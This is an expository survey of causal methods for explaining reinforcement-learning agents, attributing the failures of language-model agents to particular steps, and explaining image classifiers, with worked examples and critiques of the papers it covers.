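*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) added a representation of the policy. It started from a study in which 30 people watched StarCraft II agents and wrote 240 explanations of their behaviour. The explanations mostly mentioned a future action that the current one made possible. One participant wrote that you need an army to attack, and that training marines gets you one. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For instance, a storm leaves water on the road, which enables the ice that causes an accident. However, two thirds of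 the participants had already seen explanations generated by a program, which may have influenced what they wrote.

The resulting method predicts the enabled action with a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences. It also fits a decision tree to the agent's choices, so its explanations can include both the conditions in the state that lead to an action and the action's purpose. In a study with 90 people and three tasks, including search and rescue, these explanations did better than two alternatives. However, the enabled action comes after the action it explains, so it can't have caused that action. At most, the agent's prediction of the enabled action could be a cause, but a tree fitted to the agent's behaviour can't show whether the agent makes such predictions.

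Both methods need a person to draw the graph. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) learns it from data instead. The method treats the current state and action as inputs and the next state as output, and draws an arrow from an input to an output if the two remain statistically dependent once all the other inputs are known. A neural network then predicts each output from its inputs. The network weights each state variable by how much it contributes, and calculates these weights from the numerical value of the action. This allows continuous actions, since no action needs its own graph.

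To explain an action, the program simulates the most likely next steps under the agent's policy, keeps only the arrows with large enough weights, and highlights the paths from the action to the rewards. To explain why the agent chose one action rather than another, it compares the paths for both. Yu and colleagues also use the model to train the agent, and argue that this makes the explanations more faithful to what the agent intends. This training does tie the policy to the model's predictions, but the arrows still describe how the world responds to actions. A large weight shows that the network relies on a variable for its prediction, which is weaker evidence than intervening on the variable would provide.

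### Which features and rewards led to the choice

A causal model can identify what caused an agent's choice only if it includes the process that produced the choice. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) builds two such models. One contains the features of the state and the action the policy chooses in that state. The other contains the calculation that produced the policy.

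The second model applies to planners, programs that know the transition probabilities and rewards of their Markov decision process and calculate the best policy from them. The calculation assigns each state a value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over the possible next states s′

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent picks the action with the best expected result. Nashed and colleagues treat every transition probability, reward and value as a variable, and use this formula for the equations that relate them. One can then change a reward and recalculate to see whether the agent would choose differently. The causal order is the reverse of the order in time, because the values of later states determine what the agent does now.

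The MeanRESP algorithm searches for causes under the 2001 and 2005 versions of the HP definition, which allow variables in the witness set to take values they didn't have. For each candidate cause, it tries possible witness sets and settings. It checks that the new settings alone leave the action unchanged, and then that also changing the candidate changes the action. The score is the share of cases in which both conditions hold, divided by one plus the number of variables in the witness set.

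On a dry day, the delivery robot's low battery gets the highest possible score, 1, because changing it is enough to keep the robot out. In the rain, changing the battery matters only if the weather is also set to dry. Dry is one of two possible weather settings, which gives 1/2. Dividing by two for the one witness variable gives 1/4. The rain also gets 1/4. A but-for test would miss both causes, because changing either one alone would not keep the robot out. One variant of the score also divides by the number of values the candidate can take.

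Nashed and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot on a grid that has four goals, a repair station and some dangerous squares. The robot breaks down if it goes too long without repair. In one scenario, it turns left with two steps remaining before a breakdown. The short time remaining gets the highest score, 0.85, because the robot would have broken down on its way to the nearest goal.

Two other scenarios show what can be learned from changing rewards. In both, the robot turns left at the same square. When a repair takes away a point, the rewards at goals 1 and 3 are both causes of the turn. When a repair adds two points, the reward at goal 1 is no longer a cause, because the robot is heading for the repair station to collect points there indefinitely. Since the turn is the same in both scenarios, the badly set rewards can be detected at that square only by examining its causes.

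The results depend on which alternatives the analyst allows. Rewards in this example can range from −100 to 100, and the reward at goal 4 is already 100. No permitted change to that reward would alter the decision, so it doesn't count as a cause, but it might have with a wider range. The method also changes each feature of the state separately, so it can treat a square as a repair station without moving the robot, even though the map has no station there.

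For an agent controlled by a neural network, only the model of state features is available, because the network doesn't represent rewards and transitions in a form one can change. That model has no variables between the features and the action. MeanRESP therefore gives the same scores for both robots, the one that checks its battery first and the one that considers battery and rain together, although the low battery preempts the rain only in the first. To tell them apart, one would have to intervene on variables inside the network.

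The choice of definition can also matter a great deal. For 60 states from each of four environments, Nashed and colleagues compared scores under the 2001 and 2005 HP definitions with Shapley values, which measure a feature's average contribution to an output across combinations of the other features. In a simulated taxi task, scores under the two HP definitions had a correlation of only 0.39, while scores under the 2001 definition had a correlation of 0.71 with Shapley values. All the scores were estimated from random samples, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

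In one study, 189 people watched three clips of a simulated self-driving car and ranked seven explanations by how well they would help someone understand it. They preferred causal explanations to simpler ones based on the same type of information. After a lane change, for example, a simpler explanation included only that the car had been in the left lane, while the causal one also included that it was two seconds from a collision and the right lane was empty. The type of information also mattered, since participants ranked a non-causal explanation based on the state above causal explanations based on rewards or transitions.

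In another study, 199 people were told they were either passengers or drivers who could take over the car. They rated how explanations affected their trust and understanding, and whether the explanations were necessary. The two groups differed significantly only on explanations that mentioned likely future states. Neither study tested whether people could predict the car's behaviour, so the results show which explanations people like, but not which ones give them a correct understanding.

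Nashed and colleagues add that their method can't explain the outcome of an action, such as why a robot that tried to go left slipped and ended up somewhere else. The outcome depends on what happened in the environment on that occasion, which the calculation of the policy doesn't include.

### Situations in which the agent acts differently

Another way to explain a decision, besides testing features one by one, is to search for a similar situation in which the agent would have done something else. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four ways of finding such situations. The agent in the study moves bicycles between five stations in a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. It receives 38 features as input, such as the number of bikes at each station and the weather, and chooses where to take bikes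 from, where to bring them and how many to move.

GANterfactual-RL trains a neural network to turn a state into a similar one in which the agent acts differently, while another network learns to spot unrealistic states. It needs only a record of the agent's behaviour. The other three methods are versions of RACCER, which runs the simulator to find states that the agent could reach. It ranks states higher if they are few steps away, likely under the agent's policy, and reached reliably despite chance events. The original version searches a tree of possible actions from the current state. RACCER-Advance also searches forward from the current state, but with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the best. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and looks for different past actions that would have led to a different decision now.

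| Method | Realistic states | Share of features changed | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | under a millisecond, after more than half a day of training |
| RACCER, tree search | 100% | 31% | 191 seconds |
| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 57% | 35 seconds |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 59% | 71 seconds |

All four found an alternative for 99 of the 100 states that Gajcin and colleagues tested. A state counted as unrealistic if, for example, a station held more bikes than it had room for. Gajcin and colleagues list the lack of a user study as a limitation.

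These searches are closely related to the modified HP definition. When features affect the action directly and don't affect each other, holding some of them at their actual values makes no difference, since they would have kept those values anyway. A cause under the modified definition is then any set of features that can be changed to alter the action, as long as changing only some of them would not alter it. For the robot in the rain with a low battery, the closest situation in which it stays out has a full battery and dry weather, so the cause is the low battery and the rain together.

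The alternatives in the bike-sharing study don't meet that standard because they change too many features. Even the tree search changes about 12 of the 38 on average, and GANterfactual-RL changes about 26. A cause must be among the changed features, but most of them may be irrelevant. Finding the cause would require searching for a smallest set of those features that still changes the action. The resulting state would sometimes be unrealistic, since the number of bikes at one station may not be able to change without a change elsewhere.

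The methods also differ in how much they explain about the original decision. A state that the agent could reach in the future can show what would change its behaviour, but it cannot have caused a decision the agent has already made. RACCER-Rewind comes closer to identifying a cause because it changes earlier actions and observes their effect on the current one. However, it looks for alternatives that would work reliably across many possible runs, whereas a strict counterfactual would keep the chance events of the actual run, such as which customers turned up that morning.

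Another problem is that when an agent has many possible actions, even slight influences can count as causes. Gajcin and colleagues accept any change in the action, so a state in which the agent moves six bikes instead of seven counts as an alternative. The problem is worse with continuous actions. If a car's steering angle depends even slightly on the temperature, a change in temperature alters the exact angle, so the temperature passes the but-for test for that angle. The analyst can avoid this by choosing a broader outcome, such as "the car steered at least ten degrees to the left", but then the causes depend on how the analyst defines the outcome.

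### Does the model describe the policy or the environment?

A correct action influence model describes the agent's world, so it would stay the same if the agent had a different policy, because supply depots would have the same effects whoever built them. Nashed and colleagues' model of state features describes the policy, so it would change completely. If the same policy moved to a different world, only the action influence model would change.

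A model learned from the agent's behaviour can mix the two. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns graphs from recorded runs without a predefined causal structure. Experts choose variables that people can understand. For every ordered pair of these variables, the program fits a statistical model that predicts the change in one from the other, taking the remaining variables into account. It then estimates how the prediction would differ if the possible cause had a higher value, and draws an arrow if at least 95 per cent of the estimates' central range lies on one side of zero. One graph summarises all the runs, and a local graph gives the estimated effects in a particular state.

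The main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which blue and red armies fight on a grid. The variables are the numbers of each type of unit on each side. An arrow in the graph from blue barracks to blue light units would reflect both the rules and the agent's policy, because only barracks can produce light units, but more barracks lead to more light units only if the agent orders them. An arrow from blue units to red units would also depend on the opponent's policy. If the agent started losing to a new opponent, such a graph might change even though the agent was the same.

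The graphs describe the policy more directly when the agent's action is one of the variables. Zhang and colleagues tested this in four environments by using the arrows leading into the action to predict it, and compared the results with those of a linear model and a decision tree that could use all the features.

| Environment | Variables | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
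| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel (a two-player ball game) | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The test included only situations in which the graph had at least one arrow into the action. Accurate predictions also don't prove that an arrow is causal. If a low battery and a dark sky usually occur together, a model can predict docking from either one, even if the robot has no light sensor. CausalXRL accounts for all the other recorded variables to avoid such mistakes, but this works only if the experts haven't left out anything important. With access to the policy, one could check an arrow directly by changing the input and seeing whether the action changes.

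CausalXRL estimates an average effect among situations with the same values of the other variables. This is close to a but-for test if those variables include everything relevant. For the robot with a low battery in the rain, an accurate local graph would have no arrow to docking from either the battery or the rain, since either condition alone is enough to make the robot dock. The docking would then appear to have no cause, although it has one under the HP definition, which allows both variables to be changed together.

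The graphs can also contain loops, which the acyclic models behind the HP definition don't allow. In one MicroRTS situation, more heavy units lead to fewer ranged units and vice versa, because the agent has to choose what to spend its resources on. When Zhang and colleagues required the central 99 per cent of the estimates to lie on one side of zero, both arrows in this loop disappeared from the overall graph.

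One of the eight experienced strategy-game players in their user study found this loop confusing until the experimenter explained it. The players predicted what would happen next, and got 8 of 8 questions right with the local graphs and 4 of 8 without them. Without the graphs, they could look at earlier states and at scores for how much each feature mattered. One sample question was which type of unit an increase in enemy heavy units would affect first, which is close to asking what the arrows show. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory, and describe the graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour that aren't meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning.

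## Which step or which agent caused an outcome?

An operator who understands why the robot took each of its actions may still not know which of them led to a failed delivery. In a deterministic simulator, the operator can change an action, rerun the rest of the trajectory and see whether the delivery still fails. But most agents work in environments with some randomness, where the second run might turn out differently by chance alone.

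### Counterfactuals when chance plays a part

Suppose the robot can reach an office by the lift or by the ramp, and each route succeeds half the time. Today it took the lift and failed. Whether the ramp would have worked depends on why deliveries fail, and these probabilities are consistent with at least three explanations.

| Why deliveries fail | Chance that the ramp would have worked |
|---|---|
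| The recipient is out half the time | 0 |
| Obstacles block each way half the time, independently | 0.5 |
| A cleaner always blocks one of the two ways, each equally often | 1 |

In a structural causal model, these explanations differ in how the noise in the two actions' results is related. The results can depend on the same coin flip, on separate flips, or on the same flip with opposite effects. If the log contains only the route and the result, we cannot tell the three apart however many deliveries it covers, because the robot never takes both routes on the same occasion. Some of the apparent chance comes from a variable missing from the log, so also recording where the cleaner was would help.

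*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows that even a fully specified Markov decision process has this problem. Buesing and colleagues avoided it in Sokoban because its moves follow fixed rules, but other environments require an assumption that no data can test.

The usual assumption for yes-or-no outcomes is monotonicity, which means that if one action is more likely to succeed than another, it never fails when the other would have succeeded. When two actions are equally likely to succeed, this holds in both directions, so they succeed and fail on the same occasions. The assumption therefore implies that the ramp would have failed too, which is correct if the recipient was out but not if the cleaner was in the lift.

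Monotonicity does not apply directly when there are more than two possible results. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible next states, in which state 2 actually occurred.

| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chance under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A simple way to model the chance is to draw a number between 0 and 1 and give each state a slice of that range. The alternative action would have led to state 3 if the slices are in numerical order, but to state 4 if states 3 and 4 swap places. State 3 is a strange answer, since the alternative action makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged.

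Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers by requiring counterfactual stability. Under this condition, a different state could have occurred only if the alternative action multiplies its probability by more than it multiplies the probability of the state that occurred. The factor is 1 for state 2, which occurred, about 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so the result would have been state 2 again or state 4.

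The Gumbel-max model meets this condition. It gives each possible result j a score and picks the highest:

Y := the j with the largest log p_j + g_j

Here p_j is the probability of j under the chosen action, and each g_j is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution. This reproduces any set of probabilities. To compute a counterfactual, one samples values of g that produce the actual result, keeps them, and recalculates the scores with the alternative's probabilities. In the example, this gives a 77 per cent chance of state 2 and a 23 per cent chance of state 4. For the lift and the ramp, the scores don't change, so the answer is again that the ramp would have failed.

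Oberst and Sontag knew of no other model that meets the stability condition and fits any set of discrete probabilities, but they hadn't proved that none exists. A more cautious approach is to report the range of answers that fit the data. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) mentions this as a slower alternative to a single estimate. For the robot, the range is 0 to 1, which is uninformative. If the ramp succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the range would narrow to between 0.8 and 1.

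Oberst and Sontag used their model to look for flaws in a medical policy. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, under a policy that worked well. They then trained a new policy on the records, with glucose levels and diabetes status hidden. The new policy was much worse than the old one, but standard methods predicted that it would do better, and the average of the counterfactual estimates was just as optimistic.

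The counterfactuals were more useful for picking out individual patients. In about a tenth of the runs, the patient died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. The full record of one such patient included dangerously low glucose at times when the new policy would have stopped treatment. A doctor reviewing that record could spot the flaw in the policy, but the counterfactual was unreliable because the model lacked an important variable.

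### Several agents with partial information

When several agents act in the same world, a change in one agent's action can change what the others do. The standard model for agents that each see only part of the world is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, express this process as a structural causal model. For each agent and step, they add a variable for the agent's information state, which is everything its policy uses to choose an action. They assume that the policies and the context are known, and allow only actions as causes.

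One of their examples creates a problem for the but-for test. An assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will poison it unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Changing only the first action wouldn't save the victim, because the assassin would then use the second chance. Preventing the death requires setting both actions to "don't poison", so the but-for cause is the pair of poisoning the water at the first chance and not poisoning it at the second. The HP definition gives a better answer because it holds the second action at its actual value, which makes the first a cause by itself.

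Another example creates a problem for the HP definition. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. If we hold the assassin's choice of wine fixed, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice of water counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote, so the bodyguard couldn't have prevented the death. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that normality doesn't help, because if worlds in which the poison and the antidote end up in the same drink are too abnormal to consider, the assassin's action is no longer a cause either.

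Their own definition works as follows:

1. Find a set of actions that could have been different in a way that prevents the outcome, such that changing only some of them in that way would not have been enough.
2. For each action in the set, compare the agent's information state in the actual run with its information state in the changed run.
3. If the two are the same, the action is part of the cause. If they differ, it is part of the contingency, the conditions under which the cause counts as one.

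In the first example, the set contains both of the assassin's actions. At the first chance, the assassin knew the same things in both runs, so that action is the cause. At the second chance, the water was poisoned in the actual run but not in the changed run, so that action is part of the contingency. In the second example, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the bodyguard's action is unnecessary and only the assassin's is a cause.

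Triantafyllou and colleagues treat later reactions in this way because the change removes the circumstances the agent was reacting to. For example, the assassin left the water alone only because it was already poisoned, which is no reason to count that restraint as a cause of death.

However, step 1 leaves out any reaction that an agent would have had anyway, so the contingency always contains reactions that the agents' policies would not have produced, such as the assassin passing up a second chance. The modified HP definition also allows such reactions, but it holds them at their actual values, whereas Triantafyllou and colleagues allow any value. This restores some of the freedom that Halpern removed in 2015.

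*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* attributes the total counterfactual effect of an action partly to how the agents behave afterwards and partly to how the environment responds. For the bodyguard, such an account could include the fact that moving the antidote changes nothing because the assassin adapts.

### Sharing out responsibility

Triantafyllou and colleagues also adapt Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility to agents that take several actions. An agent's responsibility is m/k, where m is the number of its actions in the cause and k is the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency. If there are several causes, the agent's responsibility is the highest of the resulting values.

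This measure assigns less responsibility to persistent wrongdoers. An assassin who would have tried only once has a responsibility of 1, while one who would have tried again has 1/2, because the second attempt adds an action to the contingency. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore leave an agent's own actions in the contingency out of k, which gives both assassins a responsibility of 1. They also average over all the causes instead of taking the highest value, so an agent with more ways to change the outcome can get a larger share.

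They tested the definitions on a card game for two teams of two. All players have the same set of numbered cards. In each round, each player bids one card for a prize, and the team with the higher total wins it. They analyzed 250 games that one team failed to win, looking for the actions by its two players that caused that result.

Even in a simple game, an outcome can have many causes. In a five-round game that ended in a 0–0 draw, there were 19 combinations of cause, alternative actions and contingency. One player could have won the game for the team by changing only the opening card. The other had more alternatives for the opening card, but each also required a different card later. If only the highest value counts, the first player has a responsibility of 1 and the second 1/2. If the values are averaged with each cause counted once, both players get about 0.48. If every combination is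 counted, the first gets about 0.32 and the second about 0.61. Which player was more responsible therefore depends on the measure, and Triantafyllou and colleagues don't single out one set of weights as correct.

In six-round games, the two players took 12 actions between them. In most of these games, the HP definition counted at least two actions as parts of causes although they were reactions to changed circumstances, and the but-for test counted at least three such actions. Most games had at least 13 actual causes. Correcting the results to fit the new definition's requirements changed the players' responsibility. The largest total change in any game was 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the measure, so typical changes were smaller.

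The search covered all alternative actions, but only causes and contingencies with up to four actions in total. It also used the Gumbel-max model for chance, so some verdicts may depend on that assumption.

### Correcting a language model's steps

A language-model agent works through a task in steps, writing out its reasoning, calling tools such as a search engine and reading the results. When it fails, developers have a full transcript but often can't tell which step caused the failure. Asking another language model to find the step from the transcript doesn't work well. On the Who&When benchmark, the best method found the right step only about 14 per cent of the time.

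*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) intervenes on the steps instead. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections. The program inserts each correction, recomputes the steps that follow, and checks whether the task now succeeds. The step's causal responsibility score is 1 if any correction works and 0 otherwise. If several work, the program keeps the one that changes the least text.

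They compared this with two methods, Self-Refine and Self-Reflection, in which the model criticises its answer and writes a new one.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired by CausalFlow | Better of the two other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 52.4% | 21.3% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 488 | 41.2% | 80.3% |
| SealQA Hard (questions that need web searches) | 146 | 21.9% | 17.3% |
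| MedBrowseComp (medical questions) | 335 | 44.5% | 6.7% |

In total, CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs. Self-Refine repaired far more of the Python programs, though with larger edits.

The comparison isn't entirely fair because the model that proposes corrections is given the right answer, while the prompts for the other two methods don't contain it. The model's instructions forbid it to use the answer directly, but removing the answer still reduced the share of proposals that worked from 63 to 41 per cent on SealQA Hard and from 65 to 59 per cent on MedBrowseComp. Removing it made no difference on the mathematics problems and slightly improved the Python results.

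Bonagiri and colleagues reran and tested only the Python programs. For the other benchmarks, a language model predicted or graded the outcome. They also checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two search benchmarks. Of the repairs they could judge, 91 per cent were correct on SealQA Hard and 86 per cent on MedBrowseComp.

The repairs don't show that the method finds the step at fault. Bonagiri and colleagues report a precision of 0.68 to 0.84, but they count a flagged step as correct if some replacement for it makes the run succeed, which is the same test that flagged the step. A perfectly repeatable test would therefore have a precision of 1 even if it flagged the wrong steps.

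### Resampling a step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) examines what the agent itself might have done differently. The program keeps everything before a step unchanged, has the same model choose that step again, and continues the run from there. It does this many times and measures how much less often the bad outcome occurs. It can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model.

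Resampling has a confound, because every later step is also chosen again. Suppose a customer-service agent looks up an order, wrongly decides to give a refund and then issues it. If the agent makes the wrong decision 30 per cent of the time and always carries it out, resampling gives these results:

| Step resampled | Chance of a wrong refund | Change from the actual run |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 0.3 | −0.7 |
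| Deciding on the refund | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Issuing the refund | 1 | 0 |

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision, but only because resampling it also gives the agent another chance to decide. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically clear effect. This step, called the point of commitment, is the decision in this case.

This rule finds the last chance to avoid the failure, which isn't always the step where the agent made the mistake. If the agent reviewed each refund before issuing it and caught a fifth of the mistakes, resampling the review would also sometimes prevent the failure. With enough reruns to detect that effect, the rule would select the review rather than the earlier decision.

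The program can also divide the effect among several steps using Shapley values, with steps in place of features. Shah tested this on an artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The stated total effect of 0.91 implies that each goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when resampled. If both are resampled, the chance of failure is 0.09. Holding one of them at the wrong action it actually took raises this to 0.3, and holding both raises it to 1. Each step therefore adds 0.21 if it is held first and 0.7 if it is held second, an average of about 0.455. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about 0 for a third step that didn't matter.

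Under the HP definition, both steps would be but-for causes with a full responsibility of 1. Shapley values measure something different, because they divide a fixed total. Like the HP definition, though, they include cases in which later steps keep their actual values while an earlier one changes, which matters for preemption. Suppose an agent deletes a file at step 4 but would otherwise have deleted it at step 6. Correcting or resampling step 4 and rerunning the rest doesn't save the file, so a but-for test shows no effect. If step 6 keeps its actual action, which was to leave the files alone, changing step 4 does save the file.

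Shah validated the method only on artificial models with known causes. Because the later steps get new noise, its results describe what tends to happen from a given step onwards, not strictly what would have happened in that run. Keeping the noise the same would require something like the Gumbel-max model for every word the agent writes, which Shah notes is difficult once the changed run leads to a different conversation.

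### Counterfactuals that nobody has run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to explanations based only on reading transcripts, because a judge who reads a completed log can't distinguish what caused the failure from what merely occurred alongside it. They point out that some methods define causes counterfactually but never test the counterfactual. AgentLocate, for example, defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome, but has a language model estimate that step from the log.

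One proposal is that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should restore the agent and its environment to a point mid-run, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue. They could also rely on a judge whose accuracy has been established on cases tested this way.

Several methods already run such tests. Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, replays the start of a run and inserts one error, producing 12,326 cases with a known cause. REFLECT inserts a repair message into a recorded conversation and reruns the agent. DoVer edits plans or messages at saved points in multi-agent runs. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reports of how closely any method's restored runs matched the originals.

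The researchers surveyed 41 papers on agent failures to find out how common such tests are. One coder counted 22 papers that changed the history or state in the middle of a run and continued from there, and the other counted 13. The first coder found only one paper that restored a working intermediate state, and the second found three. After an inconsistency was corrected, these counts fell to zero and two. All these numbers are rough because the papers came from the researchers' own reading list and both coders were language models that read summaries instead of the papers themselves. The survey suggests that full restoration is rare in this sample, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate for the field.

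Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment on restoring runs is more informative. They saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and continued from each with a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved state didn't include the random number generator's current position, so tools could fail at different points in the copies than in the original. Once they saved that position too, all the copies matched the original runs.

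In causal-model terms, the saved states had left out part of the context. Comparing copies with each other couldn't reveal this, because they all had the same wrong context. Checking the final result wouldn't have revealed it either, because the program kept retrying failed tools until they worked, so the result was the same every time.

Language models that run on a company's servers are harder to replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to one such model, and none of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed replays exactly. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) ranks counterfactual replay as the strongest kind of evidence about what a step contributed, but adds that a text log can't be used to reconstruct hidden state, irreversible actions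 or changes in outside services. For many real failures, the best available evidence may therefore be how often the outcome changes over many reruns.

### Is one successful replacement enough?

Even a perfectly executed test can be too permissive. CausalFlow flags a step if any of its proposed corrections leads to success. In one experiment, Bonagiri and colleagues generated five corrections for each of 1,175 steps from 293 failed runs. At least two of the five worked for 851 of the steps, including 615 steps from 100 runs on mathematics problems, or about six per run. That is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that a few steps usually cause the failure.

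One likely reason is that a mistake can be fixed in many places. If an agent forgets to convert minutes to hours, correcting the calculation, adding a reminder to the plan beforehand or converting the result afterwards will all lead to the right answer, but the mistake happened only in the calculation. Some of the successes may also be false, since a language model predicted the results for these problems.

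The HP definition is similarly permissive. It counts Bob's running from the bomb as a cause of the explosion, even though he didn't know the code that would have prevented it. CausalFlow goes further by showing the right answer to the model that proposes the alternatives, which is like giving Bob the code.

Choosing the earliest step that can be corrected would give a single answer, but often the wrong one, because a good enough first step can prevent almost any later mistake. Choosing the smallest correction favours mistakes that take few words to fix. Restricting the test to normal alternatives is another option, but it requires a standard for what is normal.

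Resampling uses the agent's own behaviour as that standard. Bob's decision to run would have little effect if he would almost certainly have guessed the wrong code instead. But resampling misses an agent's most consistent mistakes. If an agent always forgets to convert minutes to hours, resampling the calculation or any other step never changes the result. Correcting the calculation would change the result and reveal the mistake.

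## What do interventions on a neural network's inputs and internals show?

A single pass through a trained neural network is easier to repeat than an agent's run, for which some of the context is usually missing. The network's code and weights specify every step from input to output, so the network is a structural causal model with no unknown equations, and the input supplies the context. Researchers can set any pixel, word or internal value and compute exactly what would follow. But a large network has millions of variables or more, and few of them stand for anything a person would recognise.

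### Which parts of an image produce its label?

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a definition of explanation that builds on actual causation. Relative to a set of contexts, some facts explain an outcome if they meet three conditions:

- Making the facts true produces the outcome in every one of the contexts.
- Whenever the facts and the outcome both hold, at least one of the facts is part of an actual cause.
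- No smaller set of these facts meets the first two conditions.

By this definition, a low battery alone explains why the robot docks, even in the rain, because a low battery is enough to make the robot dock in any weather and is always at least part of a cause.

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to photographs with a program called ReX. Their causal model has a yes-or-no variable for whether each pixel is visible or covered, and one for whether the classifier still gives the original label. An explanation is a set of pixels, all of them needed, that is enough for the original label when the rest are covered.

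A photograph has far too many sets of pixels to test them all, so ReX approximates:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles, and show the classifier each combination of them with the rest covered.
2. Give each rectangle a responsibility score, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient combination that includes it. If the label needs both rectangles on the left, each scores 1/2.
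3. Cut the rectangles that matter into smaller ones and repeat, keeping visible any other rectangle they need.
4. Do all this for 20 random starting cuts and average the scores.
5. Uncover the pixels one by one, from the highest score down, until the original label returns.

The score is high for parts that suffice, whereas the degree of responsibility described earlier is high for parts that are close to decisive. For example, one photograph of a starfish contains four separate explanations. If each were a single pixel, each would get 1 on this score but only 1/4 on the older measure, because the other three would have to be removed before removing that pixel changed the output.

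ReX assumes that covering one pixel doesn't change any other. Chockler and Halpern prove that when the pixels are independent, and some change to them would alter the label, the second condition follows from the others. A program then only has to test which pixels suffice for the label. Without independence, something can be sufficient without being part of a cause. Suppose that a low battery turns on a warning light, and the robot docks if the light is on or the battery is low. Turning on the light is always enough to make the robot dock. But when the battery is low, the light isn't part of any cause, because the low battery is a but-for cause by itself.

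Chockler and colleagues argue that the independence assumption is accurate for images, not just convenient, because a classifier receives only data and covering one part of a photograph leaves the rest unchanged. They accept that the assumption may fail for models that claim to learn causes. Chockler and Halpern were less confident and suggested that good explanations would need to consider causal connections between pixels. The features of an agent's state, such as the numbers of bikes at different stations, are often plainly not independent.

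The experiments used three classifiers, four collections of images and eight other tools. Since the other tools only rank or weight pixels, Chockler and colleagues uncovered pixels in each tool's order until the classifier gave the original label again. The table gives the average share of the image they had to uncover for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection.

| Tool | ResNet50 | ConvNext | ViT |
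|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |

ReX took about six seconds per image. In another test, Chockler and colleagues put black patches over parts of the images without changing their labels. With ResNet50, 97 per cent of the pixels in ReX's explanations lay outside the patches, compared with 85 to 92 per cent for the other tools.

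A small explanation can be fragile, though. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a set of pixels that was enough for the label "ladybug", but adding 10 or 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to a kind of newt. The set is sufficient against a blank background but not in every context, which the original definition requires. In another case, the explanation produced the label "wash basin" with a confidence of 4 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the whole picture. Kelly and Chockler therefore also look for pixels that are sufficient for the label, are necessary for it (covering them changes the label), and restore the original confidence. Using ReX's ranking, these sets averaged about 53 per cent of the image, compared with about 4 per cent for sets that only had to produce the label.

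Explaining an absence is harder still. Almost any pixel seems to explain the label "no tumour", since nearly all brain scans get that label whatever the pixel's value. Chockler and Halpern propose considering only scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring near certainty. An explanation would then include pixels that rule out a tumour at every likely site. They knew of no tool that could find such an explanation, because existing tools start by ranking pixels, and a tumour could be anywhere.

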